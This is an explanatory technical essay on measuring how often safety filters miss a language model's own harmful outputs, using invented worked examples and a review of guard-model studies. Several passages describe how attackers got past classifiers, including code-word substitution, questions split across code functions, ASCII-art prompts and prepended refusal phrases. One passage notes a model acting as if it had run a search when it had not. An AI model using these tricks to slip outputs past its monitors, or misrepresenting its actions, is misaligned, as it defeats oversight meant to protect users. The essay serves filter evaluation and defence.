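# Estimating how often a safety filter misses the harmful outputs its own model produces

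## The filter, the model behind it, and the miss rate that matters

A safety filter is a classifier that developers place around a language model to block harmful text. It takes in a request, a response or both, and either passes the text on or stops it. Most filters are themselves machine-learning models, often small language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Developers add a filter because refusal training, which teaches the main model to turn down dangerous requests, sometimes fails, and even rare failures add up at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that a service that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, should expect about one harmful output a day.

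The language model that a filter screens is called the guarded model, a term used in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a well-known filter system. A failure is a harmful output that the guarded model actually produces. Developers usually measure a filter on a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful examples assembled beforehand. The benchmark miss rate is the share of those examples that the filter passes. Users encounter the guarded model's own outputs rather than the benchmark examples, and a filter that catches nearly every benchmark example can still miss a large share of the model's failures.

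### Where a filter sits

An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. *SoK* (2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. It adds a class between these two, which works on the model's internal features or gradients while the model is processing the request.

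The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers combined an input classifier with an output classifier that ran as the response streamed out, and each read only its own side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this separation. Some had the model write "food flavorings" in place of the name of a chemical reagent, so the response looked harmless without the request. Others split a harmful question across the functions of a code file and told the model to reassemble it. To address this, the team introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the response as it streams out, together with the request that prompted it.

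Reading more text takes more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains how the production system limits the computation it needs. A probe, which is a classifier that runs on the model's internal activations and needs very little computation, screens all traffic. It sends suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier for a final decision. A cascade like this should be treated as one filter when counting misses, because a harmful exchange gets through if the probe doesn't escalate it or if the second classifier clears it.

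Filters also differ in when they check a response. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), most open guard models of the time assessed a response only once it was complete. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has one component that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response as it appears, so an operator can stop a response partway through.

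Large developers combine several of these. In September 2026, OpenAI listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection as safeguards for its model Astra. Offline detection may help the company find and stop an abuser, but it cannot take back a response the user has already read.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful text that the filter passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless text that it blocks. The filter is right when it blocks a harmful text or passes a harmless one. The same four outcomes appear in older research on software reliability. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses systems in which a "primary" program does the work and a "checker" looks for errors in its output, much as a filter checks the output of the model it guards.

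Many filters score each text and block it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Laboratory tests involve the same trade-off. Merck Manuals' *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* explains that a cutoff that identifies more patients with a disease also produces more false positives among people without it. A filter's miss rate therefore depends on its threshold, and reporting one without the other tells a reader little.

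Developers often set the threshold by the false-alarm rate, for which data are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their first systems refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around two open models and set the adjustable ones to block 1% of 805 general instructions from an outside source. They also found that this setting did not carry over from one collection of harmless prompts to another. Small differences in the false-alarm rate can affect many queries. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, and that the newer system refuses 0.05% of them. Over a million harmless queries, that is 3,800 added refusals for the first classifiers and 500 refusals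 for the newer system.

A developer who works this way sets the false alarm rate first and then has to measure how many harmful outputs the filter misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite procedure, choosing a threshold that keeps the risk of a missed detection under a set limit, however many false alarms result. In its experiment on factual errors, the monitor raised false alarms more often for Claude than for Mistral, which gave a smaller share of correct answers.

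### The own-failure miss rate

A conditional probability is the chance of one event among the cases in which another event has occurred. The notation P(A | B) reads "the probability of A given B", and its value is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. The quantity that matters for users is of this kind:

own-failure miss rate = P(filter passes the output | the guarded model's output is harmful)

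The probability is defined over a stated population of requests. In principle, anyone could measure it by sending requests from that population to the model, keeping the harmful outputs, and calculating the fraction of them that the filter passes.

Swapping the two events gives a different quantity, P(output is harmful | filter passes it). It looks reassuringly low for almost any filter on a general chatbot, because nearly all requests are harmless.

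The residual rate is the share of requests that end in a harmful output reaching the user after all safeguards have acted. With a single filter, two things have to happen for that: the model fails, and the filter passes the failure. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives

residual rate = P(model fails) × own-failure miss rate

This identity needs no assumption about how the model and filter are related. If the filter is weakest on the requests where the model tends to fail, the second factor is large, but the product is still correct. A second filter adds one more factor, the share of failures passing the first filter that also pass the second.

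Anyone who uses a miss rate measured on other material, such as a benchmark, as the second factor assumes independence, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss where the model fails than elsewhere. Alotaibi and Ahmed's exact formula for two safeguards includes a correlation term, and it reduces to plain multiplication when the correlation is zero.

Published figures sometimes let a reader solve the identity for the miss rate. Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% succeeded in the same test with the first classifiers in place. Dividing the second number by the first gives an own-failure miss rate of about 5% for that model on that set of attacks. This is not an estimate for ordinary users, because the test did not sample their requests.

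Reliability engineers had this idea first. Popov and Strigini discuss a checker's "coverage", the probability that it flags a failure of the primary system given that one has occurred. The own-failure miss rate is one minus coverage. They argue that coverage cannot be defined for a checker alone, because two primaries may produce different outputs for the same request, so the same checker judges different material behind each. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, similarly conclude that a result measured for a monitor of image-recognition systems in drones and cars holds for one model in one domain of operation, and is not guaranteed for any other model or domain. They divide the hazard of an unmonitored model into the part the monitor removes ("safety gain") and the part that remains ("residual hazard"). If every error counts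 the same, residual hazard is the residual rate, and the two parts add up to the model's failure rate.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, and simple enough to follow by hand.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are harmful and the other 990,000 never lead to a harmful output. Of the harmful requests, 9,000 are easy, meaning the model nearly always recognises and refuses them, and 1,000 are hard, perhaps because they are disguised. The model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. An output filter then misses 2% of the harmful answers to easy requests and 40% of those to hard requests.

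| Harmful requests | Number | Model fails on | Failures | Filter misses | Failures that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.09% | 109 | 37% | about 40 |

In a million requests, the model fails 109 times and the filter misses about 40 of those failures. The own-failure miss rate is therefore 40.18 / 109, or 37%. Multiplying it by P(model fails), which is 109 in a million, gives the residual rate of about 40 in a million.

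Suppose a benchmark contains one harmful answer to each of the 10,000 harmful requests, and the filter still misses 2% of the answers to easy requests and 40% of the answers to hard ones. It then misses 180 + 400 = 580 answers, so the benchmark miss rate is 5.8%.

The same filter misses 5.8% of harmful outputs on the benchmark and 37% of the model's own failures because the two sets contain different mixes of requests. Easy requests make up 90% of the benchmark but only 9 of the model's 109 failures, about 8%. The failure distribution (how the model's failures are spread over kinds of request and kinds of text) is concentrated on hard requests, where the filter also performs poorly. Request difficulty therefore raises the chance that several safeguards fail at once. Multiplying the 109 failures by the benchmark's 5.8% would give an estimate of about six harmful outputs reaching users, when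 the true figure is about 40.

The example also shows how misleading the reversed conditional probability can be. If the filter never raised a false alarm, more than 99.99% of the outputs it passed would be harmless. An operator could truthfully report that figure even though the filter missed more than a third of the harmful outputs.

The own-failure miss rate depends on both the filter and the model. If the developer retrains the model to remove the nine failures on easy requests and leaves everything else unchanged, failures drop from 109 to 100. About 40 harmful outputs still reach users, so the miss rate rises from 37% to 40%. The rate rises because the filter was good at catching the failures that were removed, even though the filter itself is no worse.

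### Input filters and requests the model would refuse anyway

An output filter can miss only when the model produces a harmful output. In the example, that happens 109 times in a million requests, which makes the filter's misses hard to study. An input filter is easier to score because it reads requests, which a tester can label as harmful or harmless without running the guarded model. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) defines its guardian model's recall over inputs, as the probability that the guardian flags an input given that the input is truly harmful.

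That is a reasonable property to want in an input filter, but it answers a different question. Of the 10,000 harmful requests in the example, the model answers 9,891 without doing harm. If an input filter passes one of these, the user gets a refusal or something equally harmless, and the miss costs nothing. A score over requests counts it in full. The score can also leave real failures out. A model may give a harmful answer to a request that no labeller would call harmful, and a recall over harmful requests has no place for such a case. (The example avoids this by assuming that harmless requests never lead to failures.)

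An input filter's own-failure miss rate is the share of requests it passes among those the model would answer harmfully if they got through. This rate is harder to measure because a blocked request produces no response in the live system. To count the failures the filter prevented, someone has to run the model on the blocked requests separately.

### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

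The population of requests can change the miss rate more than anything else. With the example's model and filter unchanged, the own-failure miss rate is 2% if a service receives only easy harmful requests and 40% if it receives only hard ones. More generally, Popov and Strigini point out that a change in the mix of demands can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They think the extremes unlikely, but anyone using an old estimate still needs some argument that the new setting resembles the one where it was measured. In medicine, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) observe in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. "Requests from paying users in one month" and "attempts by hired attackers"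 are both legitimate populations for a filter, but they will give different miss rates.

The definition of harm decides what counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues use an automatic judge that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count an output as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. In the attack tests of Cunningham and colleagues, a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric points as the response of a model without safeguards. Either rule is defensible, but changing the threshold would change which outputs enter the denominator. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, shows how much the label depends on the policy. It pairs an image with two policies that require different decisions, and credits a filter only if it gets both right. The grader is the person or model that applies the definition, and its verdict serves as the reference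 for everything else.

The definition of harm may also cover more than the filter was built to catch. Popov and Strigini distinguish checkers that contain mistakes from checkers whose specification leaves some errors uncovered. A filter built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons follows its specification when it passes a phishing email, but that email is a miss if the harm definition includes fraud. A simple count gives that miss the same weight as a missed weapons recipe. Guerin and colleagues criticise this equal weighting and let the evaluator weight errors by the hazard they create. A developer who uses simple counts can at least report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

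A filter may judge single responses, whole conversations or the actions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), and the miss rate depends on which unit is counted. If a filter blocks four of the five harmful responses in a conversation, the miss rate is 20% by response but 100% by conversation, assuming one harmful response is enough to do the damage. Research on agents uses both fine and coarse units. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports the percentage of policy-violating tool calls that a guard flags. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) counts whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of steps in a task, and records a miss when the final violating action goes ahead or the guardrail corrects it insufficiently. It calls the resulting share "residual risk", which is a confusing name because the share is taken only from risky trajectories. It is a miss rate and doesn't measure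 how often risky trajectories arise. Filters that stop a response midway also need a rule for whether a partial harmful answer counts as delivered.

The miss rate has to be measured at the threshold in use. If an operator loosens the threshold after complaints about refusals, earlier estimates no longer apply, even though the filter's weights are the same.

Finally, the estimate has to come with a record of what the filter read. The "food flavorings" response is equally harmful whichever classifier examines it, but a classifier that reads only the response has much less information than one that also reads the request. In human testing by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. These are rates of successful attack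 strategies per query, not miss rates, and the second is based on only two events. The exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it replaced, and the two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of guarded model mattered much, because earlier work had found that the robustness of the whole system depended mainly on the classifier's robustness. That may be right for determined attackers, but it can't be taken for granted when estimating how often a filter misses one particular model's failures.

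## Why benchmark miss rates do not carry over

A filter's miss rate on any set of harmful outputs is an average over the kinds of output in that set. If k stands for a kind, such as answers to disguised requests about weapons, then

miss rate = sum over all k of P(k) × P(filter passes the output | kind k)

where P(k) is the share of the set that belongs to kind k. A benchmark and a model's own failures can differ in both factors. The shares differ because a model fails on some kinds of request far more often than on others. The miss rate within a kind can differ because other models wrote the benchmark's responses, and their answers may be easier or harder to recognise than the guarded model's answers to the same requests. Some kinds of failure don't appear in the benchmark at all, so the filter's performance on them never enters the average.

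To measure the gap directly, a study would compare a filter's miss rate on the harmful outputs of the one model it guards with its miss rate on a benchmark. Two studies do part of this. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) split a test set by the model that wrote each response, but did not report miss rates. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on failures of real products, but the failures came from many different systems. Much of the other evidence uses synthetic or altered text, which can show how a gap might arise but does not measure one.

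### Refusals remove the easy cases

Refusal training tends to work best on openly harmful requests, so the remaining failures come mostly from requests that the model recognised as harmful too late or not at all. In the invented example, this change in the mix of cases accounts for the whole difference between the filter's 5.8% miss rate on the benchmark and its 37% miss rate on the model's own failures.

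A developer who knows the model's mix of easy and hard failures can correct for this by reweighting the benchmark results. The correction works in the example because the filter misses the same share of hard answers whichever model wrote them. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that the benchmark's answers came from a model without refusal training, which gives complete and explicit instructions. The filter misses 20% of that model's answers to hard requests, compared with 40% of the guarded model's more hedged answers. The benchmark miss rate is then (180 + 200) / 10,000, or 3.8%. Reweighting to the guarded model's 9 easy and 100 hard failures gives (0.18 + 20) / 109, or 18.5%, which is a better estimate but still only half the true 37%.

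Benchmark builders have good reason to use a model without refusal training, because a well-trained model would refuse most of the requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including purpose-built filters and general language models prompted to act as filters. Its 1,000 harmful responses came from an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and a second model paraphrased each one to remove traces of the first model's style. The researchers noticed that paraphrasing also removed the first model's hedges. They kept borderline requests out of the benchmark as well. These choices make the labels clearer and the comparison between filters fairer, but they also remove the half-hearted and ambiguous answers that a refusal-trained model might give when it fails.

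The same benchmark gives some idea of how much disguising a request affects detection, at least for filters that read requests. Mistral Large 3 detected 90.4% of plainly worded harmful requests and 68.2% of jailbreak prompts, averaged over four datasets. GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% and 90.5%. Disguise therefore lowers detection much more for some filters than for others, so a developer can't apply one standard correction to every benchmark result. But when the request was drawn in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), 17 of 19 systems detected less than half of the harmful prompts.

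Waibl and colleagues did not check whether these jailbreaks worked on any particular model, so the ASCII-art result matters only to a developer whose model can read such pictures and gives harmful answers to them.

### The model that wrote the response

Liu and colleagues tested nine open filters on responses to jailbreak attacks from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. They grouped the responses by which of ten models had written them and calculated each filter's F1 score on each group. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

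The scores varied a lot depending on which model wrote the responses. One version of NVIDIA's Aegis filter had the widest range of the nine filters, scoring 31.2 on responses from Llama 2 and 89.3 on responses from Zephyr. WildGuard had the narrowest, from 80.0 to 94.5. Eight of the nine filters scored lowest on Llama 2's responses. The filters and the models are now old, but this is a rare test in which researchers held the attack benchmark fixed and broke down the results by model.

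Each group contained only 33 to 69 responses, so a handful of verdicts could move a score by several points. F1 also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90 if half the responses are harmful, but 64 if a tenth are, even though it misses 10% of the harmful responses in both cases. If Llama 2 refused most of the attacks, few of its responses would be harmful, which could explain part of why its group had the lowest score. The study shows that performance depends on the author of the response, but the range in F1 can't be read as a range in miss rates.

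Liu and colleagues suggest that filters generalise poorly when they are trained on the responses of a single model. The Aegis filters were trained on Mistral's responses, whereas WildGuard and HarmBench's own two filters were trained on more varied responses and scored higher on most of the groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the original Llama Guard was trained on responses from Llama models and still had its lowest score on Llama 2. The HarmBench filters may also have had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers had used this set of responses as validation data.

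*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that which model wrote a response affects how filters judge it. The paper studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's request. Eight models answered 6,795 harmful queries with Wikipedia passages attached, producing 54,179 responses. Five filters then judged each response twice, once with the original query and once with the query and its passages. The passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average.

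How often a filter changed its verdict depended on which model had written the response, and the pattern differed between filters. Responses from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most for gpt-oss-20b. So, at least for this kind of stability, a developer can't rank models by how easy their text is to judge and expect the ranking to hold for every filter.

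A changed verdict is not necessarily a miss, because the second verdict may be correct. The researchers checked 150 changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. They had no labels for the rest of the responses, so the experiment gives no miss rate for any of the eight models. Still, it gives operators of retrieval systems another reason to doubt a benchmark whose examples contain no documents.

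A filter often belongs to the same family as the model it guards. The little evidence in *BELLS-O* suggests that this makes the filter better at detecting harmful text from that family, rather than more lenient towards it. In the first run of the benchmark, a small Mistral model acting as a filter detected about 97% of the harmful examples, far more than the other systems. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic examples, so they paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful requests and ran the test again. The Mistral filter's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

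Their explanation is that the filter had picked up statistical traces of its own family's writing and treated them as signs of harm. If so, a filter might catch more of a related model's failures than a benchmark suggests. But the evidence comes from one filter reading one model's requests in an early version of the test, and the traces came from a model writing harmful text on demand. Settling the point would take a matched comparison, in which a filter reads harmful responses to the same requests, some written by models in its own family and some by models from other families. Whether related models also share blind spots is a separate question.

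### Failures that no benchmark category covers

Benchmark builders usually choose their categories before they have seen how any particular product fails. Le Jeune and colleagues instead started from reported incidents. They reviewed more than 700 and kept 68 for which the conversation was publicly documented, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot denying the Holocaust. They then ran ten moderation systems on the conversations to see how many incidents each would have flagged.

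The moderation systems' detection rates ranged from 10.3% for the Perspective API to 76.5% for LLM Guard, but LLM Guard also raised many false alarms. The researchers had written a corrected version of each incident, in which the chatbot behaves properly, and LLM Guard flagged 35 of these 68 (51%). (The false-positive rate they report for it, 40%, is 35 divided by all 87 of its flags.) Three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, detected between 75.0% and 89.7% of the incidents with few false alarms, but their instructions included the dataset's own list of hazards, which the moderation systems did not receive.

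The kinds of failure explain much of this. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or fabrication, which a filter can't recognise reliably without a source of facts to check against. Others involved a chatbot that made unauthorised promises to customers, insulted the company that ran it or lost track of the conversation, and many filters have no category for these failures. Safety benchmarks also concentrate on deliberate abuse, which caused only 15% of the incidents, while flaws in the model caused 76%.

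Five of the filters in *RealHarm* also appear, at least by product name, in the *BELLS-O* test of harmful responses.

| Filter | Harmful responses detected by Waibl and colleagues' test | Real incidents detected in the test by Le Jeune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | 93.9% | 55.9% |
| Granite Guardian | 91.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard | 82.3% | 42.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 69.9% | 11.8% |
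| ShieldGemma | 18.0% | 35.3% |

Four of the five detected a much smaller share of the real incidents, while ShieldGemma detected a larger share. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have used different versions of a product and certainly used different definitions of harm. *RealHarm* also made detection easier for most of the filters by counting an incident as detected if the filter flagged any message in the conversation, including the user's.

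None of the *RealHarm* figures is an own-failure miss rate. The incidents come from many products over several years, and they became public because someone found them worth reporting. If a product had a filter at the time, the filter failed to stop the incident, which tilts the collection towards outputs that filters miss. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark. An operator who doesn't regard a rude remark about the company as a harm would remove some of the 68 cases and get different rates. The study does show that filters can score well on standard categories and still miss most of the failures that have embarrassed real deployers.

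The miss rate also depends on how a model's harmful responses are distributed across the standard categories. Waibl and colleagues used 100 examples from each of ten categories, so each category counts equally toward the overall rate. The larger Qwen3Guard filter, in its strict setting, missed 4.2% overall. It missed none of the responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 9% of those about self-harm, and 16% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam. If a model's harmful responses were split evenly between the last two categories, and were otherwise like the benchmark's examples, the same filter would miss 12.5% of them, about three times its overall rate on the benchmark.

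### What filters learn from their training data

Filters learn from labelled examples, and they can learn accidental patterns in those examples as rules. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train filters. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A second dataset, GR-Train, contains 19,750 refusals, only 114 of them labelled harmful.

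Developers often build training datasets for safety filters by using a safety-trained model to write the harmless responses and a model without safety training to write the harmful ones. The first model refuses and the second complies, so the data contain almost no responses that do both. A filter trained on these data can lower its error by learning to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. That rule fails when a model declines and then provides the harmful content.

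To test for this shortcut, the researchers added short refusal phrases to harmful responses. At least one of several refusal phrases changed the WildGuardMix-trained filter's verdict from harmful to harmless on more than a third of the harmful test responses. Adding unrelated sentences changed its verdict on less than 1%. Two filters trained on data with more varied harmless responses changed their verdicts on about 5% of responses, roughly as often as they did for unrelated sentences. Smaller filters were generally more susceptible than larger ones from the same family.

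WildGuard was affected most by responses that refuse and then comply, even though its scores had been the steadiest across the ten models in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Those tests may have only rarely included such responses. A benchmark built in the same way as the training data is likely to hide the problem, since, like that data, it will contain few of them.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the average effect by about four fifths by switching off a small set of internal components in seven filters, with little change in the filters' accuracy on unaltered responses. Their experiment measures how sensitive a filter is to inserted text. Converting that effect into an own-failure miss rate also requires knowing how often the guarded model mixes refusal with compliance. If the model never does this, the shortcut causes none of the filter's misses.

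Another shortcut is to judge the request and ignore the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports this in a first version of its own output filter, which scores each token as the response streams out. Given a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, the filter judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, while a filter that looked only at the prompt would get none right because it would give both responses the same verdict.

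The training data was the cause here too. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Few responses began safely and then turned harmful, so the filter could do well in training by deciding from the prompt. The developers added 106,043 responses written to correct this, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained filters. They report that the average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and that false alarms fell by 38%.

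Lenin and colleagues treat the shortcut mainly as a source of false alarms, because the filter blocks harmless answers to alarming questions. It could plausibly also cause misses. A filter that judges the request will catch harmful answers to openly harmful requests, the main kind in most benchmarks. But it will tend to pass harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, and a refusal-trained model is more likely to give harmful answers to those. The 13.9% is not a miss rate, because a filter can get a pair wrong by blocking the safe response, passing the unsafe one, or both.

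Llama Guard's classification of a response also depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a blank space, and had three generations of Llama Guard classify the responses. A blank response can't be harmful, but on average the filters put the probability that it was safe at 62% to 63% after a safe prompt and only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

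### When the gap runs the other way

A benchmark can also overstate a filter's miss rate in use, when the guarded model's harmful outputs are more blatant than the benchmark's examples. A model with weak refusal training answers openly harmful requests as well as disguised ones, and its answers may be explicit enough for almost any filter to recognise.

Suppose the invented service replaces its model with one that gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests, whether easy or hard. The new model fails 900 times on easy requests and 100 times on hard ones. If the filter's miss rates stay at 2% and 40%, it misses 18 + 40 = 58 of these 1,000 failures, so the own-failure miss rate is 5.8%. A benchmark divided equally between easy and hard requests would give a miss rate of 21%, more than three times too high. The own-failure miss rate can be low because the model often fails in ways that are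 easy to catch. The service would still be less safe than before, because about 58 harmful outputs per million requests would reach users, up from about 40.

Many benchmark builders collect difficult examples, because examples that every filter catches don't help distinguish good filters from bad ones. If ordinary users rarely attempt the attacks in such a benchmark, the filter may miss a smaller share of the model's everyday failures. A filter trained on the model's past failures could miss an even smaller share, at least until the model changes. Labelling mistakes can also raise the benchmark miss rate, because a filter that correctly passes a harmless example labelled as harmful is counted as missing it.

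## Where a sample of the model's failures can come from

To estimate the own-failure miss rate, a developer needs harmful outputs that the guarded model itself produced. These can come from live traffic, replayed conversations, test prompts, red teams, incident reports or a less restricted version of the model. The mix of failures differs from source to source, so the same filter can have a different miss rate on each. With any of these sources, the model has to answer before the filter can block anything.

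### Generate first, filter afterwards

The developer runs the model with its filter switched off, has a grader label the outputs, and then runs the filter on the harmful ones. The estimated miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the filter passes. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in this order. The model answers each prompt once, and every guardrail under test judges that same answer. One batch of labelled failures can therefore be used to compare several filters, or several thresholds for one filter.

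Their formula for "residual risk" is the probability that the guardrail accepts an output given that the output is harmful, which is the own-failure miss rate. But they describe it in words as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, which is the residual rate. The two can differ by several orders of magnitude, so it's worth checking which one an evaluation calculated.

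Switching off the filter on a live service would expose users to harmful outputs. A common alternative is logging mode, also called shadow deployment, in which a filter classifies live traffic and records the results without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues tested their newer classifiers this way. Their figure of 0.05% is the flag rate from that test, meaning the share of traffic the filter would have stopped, rightly or wrongly. Calculating a miss rate from the same logs would require finding the harmful exchanges, including those the filter didn't flag.

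Logging mode also leaves users unprotected unless other safeguards stay on. If an older filter stays on and blocks requests before they reach the model, those requests produce no failures to test the new filter on.

The invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the filter reads requests instead of responses, and passes 2% of easy harmful requests and 40% of hard ones, regardless of how the model would respond. With the filter on, the service's logs contain about 40 harmful outputs, all of which the filter passed, so its apparent miss rate is 100%. An operator might instead count every blocked harmful request as a success. The filter blocks 8,820 easy requests and 600 hard ones, which gives an apparent miss rate of 40 / (9,420 + 40), or 0.4%.

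The true rate is still 37%. The operator can recover it by sending the 9,420 blocked requests to the model offline, which would produce about 69 harmful outputs. The filter would then have missed 40 of 109 failures.

Output filters cause less trouble, because the model has already written the response and the operator can keep a copy. If the filter stops a response midway, the model may have to finish it offline before a grader can judge it. With either kind of filter, users whose requests get blocked may reword them and try again, and traffic collected with the filter off contains none of these second attempts.

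### Random samples of real use

A random sample of live traffic represents the failures that users encounter, in their actual proportions. In the invented service, such a sample gives the true miss rate of 37%. But with only 109 failures in a million responses, a grader has to read about 9,200 responses to find one.

Some failures are rarer still in real products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Automatic graders checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, rates of disallowed content ranged from 110 per 100,000 responses for sexual content to 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm. At the lower rate, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 26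 failures.

Even a sample this large leaves out part of a product's use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, traffic from outside software that calls the model, and conversations with attached files. If people with harmful aims prefer temporary chats or opt out of data sharing, which seems plausible, the sample contains too few of their requests, and a filter that struggles with disguised requests would look better than it is.

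Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured production rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards in place, so the rates describe the deployed system rather than the model alone. Such a count would miss harmful outputs that a safeguard had already prevented. Neither study reports a filter's miss rate, and neither set of production rates could be used to calculate one without further runs with the filter off.

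### Replayed conversations

Past traffic only shows how the current model fails. To learn how a new model will fail before releasing it, a developer can replay past conversations with it. Williams and colleagues cut off real conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. No user reads that response, so a developer testing a filter could safely leave the filter off.

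The new model produces the failures, but the requests and earlier turns come from the old deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the replayed rates differed from those measured after release by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A preregistered test on GPT-5.4 found no evidence that replay was better overall than the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

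Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging for a developer who wants to test a filter on recent requests, although the evidence comes from successive versions of one product.

Replay can bias the estimated miss rate if it changes the mix of failures. If it halved the rate of every kind of failure, the filter's miss rate would stay the same. But the GPT-5.4 replay underestimated disallowed sexual content by a factor of 1.2 and extremist content by a factor of 3.5. A filter that misses extremist content more often than other harmful content would therefore miss a smaller share of the replayed failures than of the real ones.

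Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues reported that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and the predictions were much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. A filter test based on WildChat would contain few failures that arise late in a conversation or while a model is acting as an agent.

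Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model was also given the original session, the code and records of past tool use, another model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures from such a set represent the work of OpenAI's staff, who probably ask for different things than the public does.

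### Harmful test prompts answered by the guarded model

An easier method is to give the guarded model a set of harmful prompts and keep the harmful answers. The model writes these answers itself, unlike the ready-made responses in many benchmarks, but whoever assembled the prompts chose the mix of requests.

OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI runs them without system-level safeguards, which is the right condition for collecting failures. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had already included this warning when it introduced tests on mental health and emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts and representative ones.

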